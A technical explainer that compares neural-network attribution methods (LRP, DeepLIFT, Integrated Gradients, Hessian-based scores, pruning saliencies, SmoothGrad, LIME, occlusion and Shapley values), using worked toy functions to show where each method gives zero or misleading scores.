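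The ε rule prevents very large scores when zⱼ is close to zero, but loses some relevance. The γ and αβ rules reduce noise by favouring positive evidence. Users often combine rules, for example ε in the last layers and γ in the convolutional ones. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) found that such a combination located objects poorly when γ was 0.01 or less. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) describes the main drawback of the modified rules as the need to adjust these settings for each dataset.

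All of these rules leave the zero in B, because they give an inactive ReLU a share of zero. Bach and colleagues allow the bias's share to be spread over the unit's inputs, which can give x a non-zero score. But if that share is split equally, even an input with a weight of zero gets part of it.

### Different scores for the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT and LRP violate implementation invariance, and give this example of two networks that compute the same function:

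- f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The expressions inside the outer ReLUs differ only when x₁ is below 1, and in that case both networks output 0. Both output 1 at (3, 1) and 0 at the reference (0, 0).

In f, the sum entering the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 while the output rises from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 0.5. Since x₁ changes by 3 and x₂ by 1, their scores are 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the inner ReLU's input rises from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is ⅔. The outer ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1.

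| Method | f: x₁ and x₂ | g: x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| LRP, biases left out of zⱼ | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| LRP, biases included in zⱼ | 3 and −1 | 3 and −1 |

DeepLIFT's scores add up to 1 in both networks, so the completeness check can't detect the disagreement. Whether the objection applies to LRP depends on the version. With biases included, the basic rule's scores equal gradient times input, which is the same for both networks because they have the same gradient.

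Sundararajan and colleagues worry that training could produce either network by chance, depending on the starting weights, and that the explanation would then change for no good reason. They say the problem occurs because the chain rule doesn't hold in general for finite changes. It does hold along a single chain of one-input units, where the intermediate changes cancel, so the disagreement arises only when a network combines several inputs.

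*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) accepts that DeepLIFT isn't implementation invariant but defends it as faster because it needs no numerical integral. In the paper's experiments on scoring hidden units, DeepLIFT was faster and gave better results than a version of Integrated Gradients for those units. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT's scores for inputs usually correlated very highly with those of Integrated Gradients.

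One can also argue that an explanation should cover the internal computation. Network g subtracts 1 from x₁ before comparing it with x₂, while f does the subtraction as part of the comparison. Someone studying the hidden units would want to know this. The argument is weaker for someone, such as a loan applicant, who only wants to know which inputs led to a decision, since both networks would treat every applicant identically.

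### Products of activations

Ancona and colleagues found a more serious problem in networks that multiply activations together. LSTMs, an older type of language network, do this to control what information they keep. On an LSTM that classified film reviews, DeepLIFT's results differed from those of Integrated Gradients and were not meaningful.

Their example of the cause is ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂). Both factors and the output are 1 at (2, 1) and 0 at the reference (0, 0). The first ReLU has a multiplier of ½ and the second a multiplier of 1. Ancona and colleagues' version of DeepLIFT uses the ordinary derivative for the product, so each factor's multiplier is the current value of the other factor, which is 1. The scores are 2 × ½ × 1 = 1 for x₁ and 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 for x₂. They add up to 2, although the output rose by only 1.

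This version lacks a rule for products, but the 2016 DeepLIFT paper has one. That rule multiplies each factor's change by the average of the other factor's values at the reference and at the input. Here that average is ½, so both inputs score ½ and completeness holds.

Splitting a product's relevance equally between its factors can still make the scores depend on the implementation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this for AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers that uses this equal split. For x₁·x₂·x₃ at (2, 3, 4), the output is 24, and the scores are 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives each input 8, and setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24.

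In transformers, attention multiplies the information from each token by a weight. CP-LRP, an earlier version than AttnLRP, treats these weights as constants and passes relevance only through the information they multiply. A study by You and colleagues compared both versions' scores with the actual effect of removing each token from the input to BERT, a language model they had trained to classify reviews. CP-LRP's scores correlated better with these effects, although AttnLRP does better in tests that insert or delete many tokens.

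Treating the attention weights as constants helped most in the middle and later layers. You et al. suggest that part of AttnLRP's error comes from its rule for the softmax that produces these weights. The rule uses a linear approximation at the current input. When the scores entering the softmax are large but similar, the derivatives at that input are a poor guide to what would happen if a token were removed.

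## Using second derivatives

Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT get around a zero gradient by evaluating the model at other inputs. Second derivatives can be computed at the input itself. They measure how quickly the gradient changes there, so they can be large even where the gradient is zero.

For a step h, the second-order Taylor approximation of the change in output is ∇f·h + ½·hᵀHh, where H is the Hessian and hᵀHh is the sum of Hᵢⱼ·hᵢ·hⱼ over all pairs of inputs. For functions A, B and C the gradient is zero, so only the Hessian term remains.

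| Function and input | Hessian | Step | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 1 | 2 | x to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B at 2 | 0 | x to 0 | 0 | −1 |
| C at (1, 1) | 2 on the diagonal, −2 elsewhere | One input to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C at (1, 1) | Same | Both inputs to 0 | 0 | 0 |

The predictions for A and C are exact because both functions are quadratic. On B's plateau, the Hessian adds nothing.

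The eigenvectors of C's Hessian also show which combination of inputs matters. An eigenvector is a direction that the Hessian only scales, and its eigenvalue is the second derivative of C along that direction. The eigenvalue is 4 for (1, −1), where the inputs move in opposite directions, and 0 for (1, 1), where they move together. The Hessian therefore identifies the difference between the inputs as the combination that matters, without the mismatched baseline that Integrated Gradients needed.

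### Pruning at a training minimum

Researchers first used this idea to score weights instead of inputs. At the end of training, the error is at a minimum, so its gradient with respect to every weight is zero. Mozer and Smolensky had dealt with the vanishing slope by switching to a different error function. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), Le Cun, Denker and Solla kept the squared error and used its curvature. If the weights uᵢ change by δuᵢ, the error changes by

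δE = Σ gᵢ·δuᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢ·δuᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼ·δuᵢ·δuⱼ + higher-order terms

where gᵢ is the gradient and the third sum covers pairs of different weights. They dropped everything except the second sum, on three assumptions:

- **Extremal:** training has converged, so the gradient is zero.
- **Diagonal:** deleting several weights raises the error by the sum of their separate effects, so the terms for pairs can go.
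- **Quadratic:** the error is close to quadratic, so the higher-order terms are small.

Deleting weight k means δuₖ = −uₖ, which gives it a saliency of

sₖ = ½·hₖₖ·uₖ²

A small weight can therefore matter more than a large one. A weight of 0.1 with a second derivative of 50 scores 0.25, while a weight of 1 with a second derivative of 0.1 scores 0.05.

They tested the method on a network with 2,578 free parameters that classified handwritten digits. The predicted rise in error matched the actual rise for the first 800 or so deletions, about 30% of the parameters. Beyond that, the higher-order terms and the interactions between deleted weights became too large to ignore. With retraining, they could delete about 60% of the parameters with almost no loss of performance.

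The diagonal assumption matters only when several weights change. Gorodkin, Hansen and colleagues (1997), in *Universal Distribution of Saliencies for Pruning in Layered Neural Networks*, point out that if one removes a single weight and leaves the rest alone, the terms for pairs vanish anyway. But pruning removes many weights, and the remaining ones can adjust. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1992), introduced Optimal Brain Surgeon, which uses the whole Hessian and calculates the best adjustment of the other weights. Its saliency for weight q is

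L_q = w_q² / (2·[H⁻¹]_qq)

where [H⁻¹]_qq is the diagonal entry of the inverse Hessian. If the Hessian is diagonal, the two formulas are the same.

Suppose C is the error of a network with weights (1, 1). Optimal Brain Damage gives each weight a saliency of 1, which is the actual rise in error if that weight is deleted and the other stays at 1. Optimal Brain Surgeon gives each a saliency of almost 0, because after deleting one weight it also moves the other to 0, so the two are equal again. (This Hessian has no inverse, so the calculation adds a small constant to its diagonal, as Hassibi and Stork do.) Each saliency is correct for its own procedure, but attribution normally leaves the other inputs as they are, so Optimal Brain Damage's formula is the closer analogue.

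Hassibi and Stork found strongly non-diagonal Hessians in every problem they studied. In one test they trained a nine-weight network on XOR, whose output is on when exactly one of two inputs is on, and then removed one weight with each of three methods. Optimal Brain Damage and deletion by size each removed a weight the network needed, and retraining couldn't repair the damage. Optimal Brain Surgeon removed a different weight and kept the error at zero without retraining. When they repeated the test from other starting weights, only Optimal Brain Surgeon removed the right weight every time.

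They avoided computing the network's second derivatives by using the Gauss–Newton approximation, which builds the Hessian from products of the network's first derivatives. This works when the network's outputs are close to their targets, because the curvature then comes almost entirely from the squared error. It would not work if A were a model output, because A's first derivative is zero, and so is every product that contains it.

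Plateaus are a problem for pruning too. In the formula that Gorodkin and colleagues derive for a network with tanh hidden units and a linear output, each training example contributes to the saliency of a weight feeding a hidden unit in proportion to the square of that unit's slope. For example, the network tanh(wx) with w = 5 might be trained on one example with x = 1 that it fits exactly. Deleting w raises the error, defined as half the squared difference, by about 0.5, but the formula predicts a rise of 0.0000004. Gorodkin and colleagues used targets of −0.9 and 0.9 instead of −1 and 1 in their experiments so that saturation would not make the approximation inaccurate.

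### The direction of greatest curvature

Baehrens and colleagues proposed a similar remedy for inputs. They interpret the explanation vector as the direction in which a short step most increases the probability of leaving the predicted class. If the gradient is zero, the second-order term determines this direction, which is the Hessian's eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

In their example with three clusters, this eigenvector is horizontal at the centre of the middle cluster, so it identifies the coordinate that separates the classes. Its sign is arbitrary, because multiplying an eigenvector by −1 gives another eigenvector. This is appropriate at a turning point, where moving in either direction has the same effect.

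For C, the eigenvector is (0.71, −0.71) or equivalently (−0.71, 0.71), since its overall sign is arbitrary. The opposite signs of its two entries show that the output changes as the inputs move apart.

The sign of the eigenvalue matters when implementing this method. Baehrens and colleagues differentiate the probability of *not* belonging to the predicted class, which has a minimum at the cluster's centre. The probability of the predicted class has a maximum there, so the eigenvalue for the relevant direction is negative. The largest eigenvalue is then 0, which belongs to the irrelevant vertical direction. Choosing the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value avoids selecting that direction. On a plateau all the eigenvalues are zero, so no choice of eigenvector helps.

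### Hessian–vector products

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has a Hessian with about 22.7 billion entries, which would take up about 90 gigabytes in 32-bit arithmetic. Most uses need only the product of the Hessian and some vector v, and this doesn't require the Hessian itself:

1. Compute the gradient ∇f as a function of the input.
2. Multiply each derivative by the matching entry of v and add up the products, which gives the single number ∇f·v.
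3. Run a backward pass from that number to the input. The result is Hv.

Step 3 works because the derivative of ∇f·v with respect to xᵢ is the sum over j of vⱼ·∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, which is entry i of Hv. For C with v = (1, 0), step 2 gives 2(x₁ − x₂). Its gradient is (2, −2), the first column of the Hessian.

Multiplying a vector by H takes about as long as computing a gradient. One such product, Hh, is enough to predict the second-order effect of a step h, which is half the dot product of h and Hh. Repeatedly multiplying a random vector by H and rescaling it each time turns it towards the eigenvector whose eigenvalue has the largest absolute value. Computing the exact diagonal of H takes much longer because it requires one product per input.

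### When the Hessian adds little to the gradient

ReLU networks need separate treatment because their logits are piecewise linear. Away from the corners, every second derivative of a logit is zero. But the softmax and the loss are curved, so the Hessian of the loss usually isn't zero. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, derive it exactly for cross-entropy loss:

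∇ℓ = W(p − y) and H = W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ

Each column of W is the gradient of one logit, p is the list of class probabilities, and y is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The matrix diag(p) is the diagonal matrix of those probabilities. With 1,000 classes, the formula reduces the search for eigenvectors to a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix. The whole calculation took about 4.2 seconds per image with ResNet-50.

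The Hessian here contains no information about the network beyond the logit gradients. If an input has a derivative of zero for every logit, as on a plateau inside the network, its row in W is zero, and so is its row in the Hessian.

Singla and colleagues also prove that the Hessian becomes nearly redundant under certain conditions. Suppose there are c classes, the predicted class has a probability close to 1, and the others each have the same small probability ε. The matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ then has one eigenvalue of about cε, c − 2 eigenvalues of about ε, and one of zero. As the number of classes grows and cε goes to zero, the largest eigenvalue dominates, and H approaches a rank-one matrix whose only direction of curvature is parallel to the gradient. The square root of the sum of the squares of the smaller eigenvalues is about 28% of the largest eigenvalue with 10 classes, and 3% with 1,000.

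They leave the case of few classes open, but for two classes the answer follows from their formula. If w is the gradient of the logit difference, the loss has gradient −(1 − p)w and Hessian p(1 − p)wwᵀ. The Hessian therefore has rank one, and its top eigenvector is parallel to the gradient at any level of confidence.

Both kinds of map show the change Δ to the image that maximizes the estimated loss minus a penalty of λ times the squared length of Δ. If the estimate uses only the gradient g, the best Δ is proportional to g. If it also uses the Hessian H, the best Δ is (2λI − H)⁻¹g, where I is the identity matrix. When H has only one direction of curvature and g is parallel to it, including the Hessian only rescales the map.

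On 1,000 photographs, the two maps were similar when ResNet-50 was confident and could differ considerably when it wasn't. The same was true of a network with sigmoid units, which the theorem doesn't cover. Singla and colleagues conjecture that the second-order maps are more faithful for uncertain predictions. They measured how far the two maps differed, but judged their quality only by eye. The similarity at high confidence may also have a simpler cause. Singla and colleagues set λ to half the Hessian's largest eigenvalue plus a fixed constant. As the probability approaches 1, the Hessian shrinks towards zero but the constant doesn't, so the penalty can outweigh the Hessian whatever its direction.

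This method can't recover a score at an exact turning point, because (2λI − H)⁻¹g is zero whenever g is zero, however strong the curvature. Since λ is always more than half the largest eigenvalue of H, the penalty for any nonzero change outweighs the gain from the curvature, so the best change is zero.

The second-order term also does little to correct for saturation in the softmax. The earlier pixel raises the logit difference by 3 per unit. When the logit difference is 10, lowering the pixel by 4 units raises the cross-entropy loss by 2.13. The gradient alone gives an estimated rise of 0.0005, and adding the Hessian term increases the estimate only to 0.0038.

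### Integrated Hessians and smoothed ReLUs

Integrated Hessians, from *Explaining Explanations* (2020), averages second derivatives along the path from a baseline, so it can also detect curvature away from the input. It applies Integrated Gradients twice, the second time to the scores from the first. For two different inputs i and j, the result is

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ st · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ(x′ + st(x − x′)) ds dt

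An input's score with itself has an extra term that averages the output's first derivative with respect to that input. All the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, and the scores with input i first in the pair add up to i's Integrated Gradients score.

The next table uses a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The pair column adds Γ₁₂ and Γ₂₁.

| Function | x₁ with itself | x₂ with itself | Pair | Total |
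|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.35 | 1 |
| The same, ignoring the corner | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 1.69 |

For C, Integrated Gradients gave both inputs a score of 0 with this baseline. Integrated Hessians splits each zero into a positive score and a negative interaction of equal size.

The last two rows show why a ReLU network needs smoothing first. All of its curvature is at the corners, where the slope jumps, so software that evaluates second derivatives at points along the path gets zero at every point. It therefore misses the interaction and gives a total of 1.69 instead of 1.

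*Explaining Explanations* replaces each ReLU in the trained network with SoftPlus, (1/β)·log(1 + e^(βz)). (The paper prints the exponent with a minus sign, which would give a mirror image of the ReLU.) SoftPlus spreads the curvature at the ReLU's corner over a region whose width is proportional to 1/β. A larger β keeps the smoothed network closer to the original but narrows this region, so the average needs more steps to capture the curvature. For a single SoftPlus unit with d inputs, the paper proves that the number of steps needed for an error of ε grows at most in proportion to dβ²/ε.

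Smoothing can also help when one uses the Hessian only at the input, but the amount matters a great deal. Here is B at x = 2 with its ReLU replaced by SoftPlus:

| β | Output at 2 | First derivative | Second derivative | Predicted change for the step to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.687 | 0.269 | −0.197 | −0.93 |
| 3 | 0.984 | 0.047 | −0.136 | −0.37 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.00005 | −0.0005 | −0.001 |

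The actual change is −1 in every row. Only the heaviest smoothing gives a prediction close to that, but it also changes the output being explained from 1 to 0.687. Baehrens and colleagues faced the same trade-off when they widened the window of their probability model.

*H-Sets* (2026), which finds groups of interacting pixels, uses a different smooth approximation from SoftPlus because it gave less noisy explanations. As printed, though, the approximation's slope still jumps at zero, so it isn't smooth everywhere. The method divides an image into segments and starts in each one from the pixel with the highest Integrated Gradients score. It then uses the Hessian to add the pixels that interact most strongly with that pixel, and repeats this from each new pixel. Because it chooses starting pixels by their Integrated Gradients scores, it could overlook a comparison like C, where both inputs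 score zero. *SmoothHess* (2023) estimates interactions without changing the network's activation functions or retraining it.

### HETA for language models

HETA, the method of Pramanik and colleagues, brings second derivatives to language models. It scores how much each earlier token contributes to the prediction of a target token, using three quantities:

- **Gate:** the share of attention-based information flow that runs from the token to the target position. It is zero if no path connects them.
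- **Curvature:** the size of the second derivatives of the target's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding.
- **Masking effect:** the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with and without the token.

The score is the gate multiplied by a weighted sum of the other two quantities, each weighted 0.5 by default. All three are non-negative, so the score can't show whether a token makes the target more or less likely.

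HETA estimates the curvature with Hessian–vector products. For each token, it builds a vector with random values of 1 and −1 at the positions of that token's embedding and zeros everywhere else. It multiplies the Hessian by this vector, sums the absolute values of the result at those positions, and averages over several random draws. This gives 2 for A and, with each input as a separate token, 2 for both inputs of C, so no score is zero. But the estimate leaves out the Hessian entries that link different tokens, although Pramanik and colleagues present token interactions as a reason for using the Hessian. C therefore gets the same curvature scores as (x₁ − 1)² + (x₂ − 1)², in which the inputs don't interact.

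They also allow a Gauss–Newton approximation for numerical stability. The curvature score for A would then be zero, because the approximation uses only first derivatives of the logits.

The paper gives flat regions as one reason to use the Hessian, but the Hessian is also zero in its own example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) at (0, 0). Only the masking effect could then give either input a score, and that depends on the replacement value. Masking with zeros, one of the options in the paper, would leave the input at (0, 0) and change nothing. The second derivative is also tiny in the paper's smooth example, log(1 + eᶻ) at a very negative z. At z = −10, it and the first derivative are both about 0.000045.

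Pramanik and colleagues tested how well the highest-scoring tokens matched those that GPT-4o and GPT-5 had both marked as necessary for answering a question. They measured agreement by F1, which combines the share of selected tokens that are correct with the share of correct tokens selected. With the gate in place, these were the results for different weights:

| Weight on curvature | Weight on masking | F1 |
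|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.68 |

Adding curvature to masking improved the scores, but curvature alone did worst. In another comparison, replacing the Hessian with squared gradients lowered F1 from 0.89 to 0.81 and cut the time for 1,000 examples from 455 to 240 seconds. This suggests that second derivatives contribute something that first derivatives don't. But the tests don't measure tokens with near-zero gradients separately, so the improvement may not come from the cases that gradient saliency misses.

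## Sampling nearby inputs and removing features

HETA computes its masking term by changing a token and rerunning the model. Several older methods rely entirely on changing inputs, without a Hessian or a path from a baseline. Some add random noise to every input at once and examine the resulting gradients or outputs. Others remove one or more inputs and measure how much the output changes.

### SmoothGrad

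Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, wanted to clean up saliency maps, which often look speckled. A network's derivative can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical, so its value at any one of them may be unrepresentative. SmoothGrad averages it over a neighbourhood:

1. Make n copies of the input, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy.
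2. Compute the gradient of the output at each copy.
3. Average the gradients.

They suggest a σ of 10–20% of the range of pixel values and about 50 copies.

For A at x = 1, a copy with noise ε has a derivative of 2ε. Positive and negative noise are equally likely, so the average derivative approaches zero as more copies are added. Squaring each derivative before averaging prevents this cancellation and gives the mean of 4ε², which is 4σ², or 1.0 at σ = 0.5. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) describes another version, VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradients. The variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean, and the mean here is zero, so VarGrad also gives 4σ² for A.

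For C at (1, 1), the derivatives are 2(ε₁ − ε₂) and −2(ε₁ − ε₂). Both average to zero and have a mean square of 8σ², which is 2.0 at σ = 0.5.

For B at x = 2, a copy has a derivative of 1 if the noise moves it below x = 1, and 0 otherwise. The average gradient is therefore the share of copies that leave the plateau. At σ = 0.5, x = 1 is two standard deviations away, so the share is only 0.023. Squaring each derivative before averaging makes no difference, because 0 and 1 are their own squares.

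| σ | A: mean gradient | A: mean square | B: mean gradient | B: chance that all 50 copies stay on the plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.04 | Almost 0 | Almost 100% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.00003 | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.023 | 32% |
| 1 | 0 | 4.0 | 0.159 | 0.02% |

At a turning point, signed gradients cancel when averaged over the noisy copies, however wide the noise is. On a plateau, the noise must be about as wide as the distance to the edge to reliably give a nonzero score, even if the signs are removed before averaging. With σ = 0.5 and 50 copies, about a third of runs on B would give a score of exactly zero.

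The order of operations also affects the result when a program takes absolute values. Averaging the gradients and then taking the absolute value gives 0 for A, while taking the absolute value of each gradient before averaging gives 0.80 at σ = 0.5. Sarpong and Commey define SmoothGrad the second way, so two implementations of SmoothGrad can give conflicting results about whether A's input matters.

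*Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (Seo, Choe and colleagues, 2018) expands both methods as Taylor series. SmoothGrad becomes the plain gradient plus terms containing the output's third, fifth and higher odd derivatives, which are all zero for A. VarGrad's series starts with the second derivatives and has no gradient term, so it can detect an input at a turning point but can miss important inputs elsewhere. For f(x) = 10x, every noisy copy has a gradient of 10, so the variance is zero even though x strongly affects the output. The mean squared gradient is 100, so it is a safer measure for finding overlooked inputs.

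*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves that if the gradient's size never exceeds G, SmoothGrad's expected scores at two inputs differ by at most G/(2σ) times the distance between them. Wider noise therefore limits how abruptly the scores can change. This casts doubt on Seo and colleagues' conclusion that SmoothGrad doesn't smooth the gradient, which they base on the absence of a smoothing term in the series. The series is also a poor guide to ReLU networks. For B at x = 2, every term is zero, but the true average at σ = 0.5 is 0.023.

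Noise that is too wide causes other problems. Luo, Barut and Jin, in *Statistically Consistent Saliency Estimation*, estimate slopes from noisy copies of an image. They warn that if the noise is too weak, the predictions don't change and the scores are near zero, while very strong noise leaves nothing of the original image. They chose a width by trying several on many images. Noise can also push pixels out of their valid range. For example, half the noisy copies of a completely black pixel are darker than black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes some of the speckle that remains in SmoothGrad maps to such values, and puts their share at up to 12.6%.

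Independent noise is also inefficient at moving a unit with many inputs off a plateau, because the changes to different pixels mostly cancel. If a unit adds up 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 1, noise with σ = 0.1 typically changes the sum by about 10, while darkening every pixel by 0.1 changes it by 1,000.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to the original model's outputs on changed versions of an input. LIME needs no gradients, so it also works on decision trees and on models that a user can only query.

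1. Divide the image into patches of similar pixels.
2. Create many masks, each of which switches some patches off. A switched-off patch becomes grey.
3. Run the model on each masked image.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from which patches are on, giving more weight to masks that leave the image nearly intact. Its coefficients are the scores.

To keep the explanation short, LIME first selects a limited number of patches. For text, it removes words instead.

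LIME has helped identify classifiers that make correct predictions for bad reasons. One text classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that its predictions relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

Whether LIME detects a turning point depends on how it changes the input. Agarwal and colleagues study a version for continuous inputs, C-LIME, which adds Gaussian noise and fits an ordinary linear regression. They prove that its expected scores equal SmoothGrad's. When every input has the same noise width, the score of input i is

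cov(aᵢ, f(a)) / σ²

where a is a random noisy copy. For A, this is the mean of ε³ divided by σ², which is zero because positive and negative noise cancel. For B, it is again 0.023 at σ = 0.5.

A poor fit can show that an input affects the output even when the slope is zero. For A at σ = 0.5, the best line is flat at a height of 0.25, although the output at the input itself is 0. The outputs vary from copy to copy, and the line explains none of that variation. For an ignored input, the outputs wouldn't vary at all. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend reporting how well the linear model fits the samples along with the scores.

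With on/off masks and zero as the "off" value, LIME compares inputs that are much farther apart. A has only two masks, on and off, which give outputs of 0 and 1, so its score is −1. The same calculation gives B a score of 1.

For C, the scores depend on how the masks are weighted. C outputs 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. If all four masks have equal weight, both inputs score 0. If each removal halves a mask's weight, both score −0.33. If the mask with both inputs off has no weight, both score −1. The scores for the two inputs that C compares are therefore close to 0 when the weighting function is broad and move toward −1 as it narrows.

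Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe eight methods, including LIME, SmoothGrad, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, as linear approximations over different neighbourhoods. They prove that unless the model is linear, any linear explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood is inaccurate in some other. The best line has a slope of 0 for small symmetric changes to A, and a slope of −1 for comparing x = 0 with x = 1. One therefore has to decide which changes are of interest before choosing a method.

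The difference between these neighbourhoods also matters for images. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that adding up the derivatives of a patch's pixels can approximate LIME's score for that patch, but that for complicated functions the gradient at the image alone doesn't always give a satisfactory linear approximation.

### Occlusion

Occlusion is simpler, because it removes one part of the input at a time and doesn't fit a model. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability drop sharply, and the network predicted "tennis ball" instead. In a photograph of a car, the most active feature map in the fifth layer responded to text on the car, but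 the prediction was most sensitive to a wheel. The part of an image that produces a strong internal response may therefore have less effect on the prediction than another part.

An input's occlusion score is the original output minus the output after removing that input. With zero as the replacement, the scores are −1 for A, 1 for B, and −1 for each input of C. None of these scores is zero, so occlusion detects all three cases that gradient saliency misses.

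Occlusion can still give a misleading score of 0 when the output happens to be the same at the input and at the replacement. For A at x = 2, the output is 1, and replacing x with 0 also gives 1, so the occlusion score is 0 although the gradient is 2. A second replacement value would reveal the effect of x.

Redundancy is a more common cause. In the two-input version of B, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1), removing either input leaves the output at 1, so both score 0. The two eyes of a face in a photograph might be redundant in the same way. Removing larger patches helps if the redundant parts are close together, but not if they are at opposite ends of the image.

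The choice of output still matters. If covering a patch lowers a logit difference from 10 to 5, the probability falls by less than 0.007.

*One-Step Pixel-Level Perturbation-Based Saliency Detector*, by Kim, Cho and Chung, uses a single backward pass instead of running the model separately for every pixel. It estimates the squared change in output when the colours in a small area change, and combines the effects of all possible colour changes. This avoids a weakness of darkening, which has little effect on an object that is already dark. But the estimate uses a first-order Taylor approximation, so it is zero for A, B and C, a problem that occlusion avoids.

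### Shapley values

Shapley values handle redundancy by removing inputs in every possible combination. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) made them a standard attribution method under the name SHAP.

Let v(S) be the output when the features in set S keep their values and the others are missing. Start with every feature missing, add them one at a time in some order, and credit each with the change it causes. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders:

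φᵢ = Σ |S|!·(d − |S| − 1)!/d! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S that doesn't contain feature i, and d is the number of features. The credits within each order add up to the total change in output, so Shapley values satisfy completeness. In the two-input version of B, whichever input comes first gets a credit of 1 and the other gets 0, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

For C with a baseline of 0, the calculation is:

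| Order | After the first input | After the second input | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Average | | | 0 | 0 |

Both inputs score zero even though every credit in the table has size 1. No other way of averaging could avoid this, because completeness requires the scores to add up to 0, and the inputs have interchangeable roles, so their scores must be equal.

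*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason. Any v is the sum of an even part, which has the same value for a set of features and for its complement, and an odd part, which has opposite values for the two. Shapley values depend only on the odd part. For C, v is 0 for both the empty set and the full set, and 1 for either input alone, so it is purely even and both Shapley values are 0.

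Lundberg and Lee prove that LIME's linear fit returns Shapley values with particular weights and no complexity penalty. These weights are infinite for the masks that keep every feature or none, which forces the fit to satisfy completeness. This version, called Kernel SHAP, therefore gives C the same two zeros.

### Interaction scores

A score for each pair of inputs can recover what the separate scores lose. The basic quantity is

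v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

which is zero if the effects of the two inputs simply add up. For C, it is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2.

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) combines this pair score with a score for each input, the effect of adding that input to the baseline. With more than two inputs, it averages the pair score over the sets of other inputs that could already be present. The single-input and pair scores together satisfy completeness.

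The next table compares these scores with occlusion and Shapley values, using a baseline of 0 throughout.

| Function and input | Occlusion | Shapley values | Shapley–Taylor, single inputs | Shapley–Taylor, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | |
| B at 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| C at (1, 1) | −1 and −1 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | −2 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 | −1 |
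| x₁·x₂ at (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 1 |

C's single scores have opposite signs under occlusion and Shapley–Taylor because occlusion removes an input from the full set, while Shapley–Taylor adds it to the empty set. Both changes raise the output to 1. The last two rows have identical Shapley values but different pair scores. The negative score shows that either input can substitute for the other, and the positive score shows that both inputs are required.

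An older measure, the Shapley interaction index, also gives C's pair a score of −2. But its scores for single inputs are the ordinary Shapley values, which are both 0, so the scores add up to −2 even though the output hasn't changed. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that this lack of completeness can exaggerate interactions or give them a misleading sign.

Pair scores take a lot of computation, so in their experiments Dhamdhere and colleagues first selected the features with high Shapley values or Integrated Gradients scores. With a baseline of (0, 0), both methods give C's inputs scores of zero, so this selection would discard the pair that matters. Selecting by occlusion scores would keep that pair but lose the redundant pair in the fourth row.

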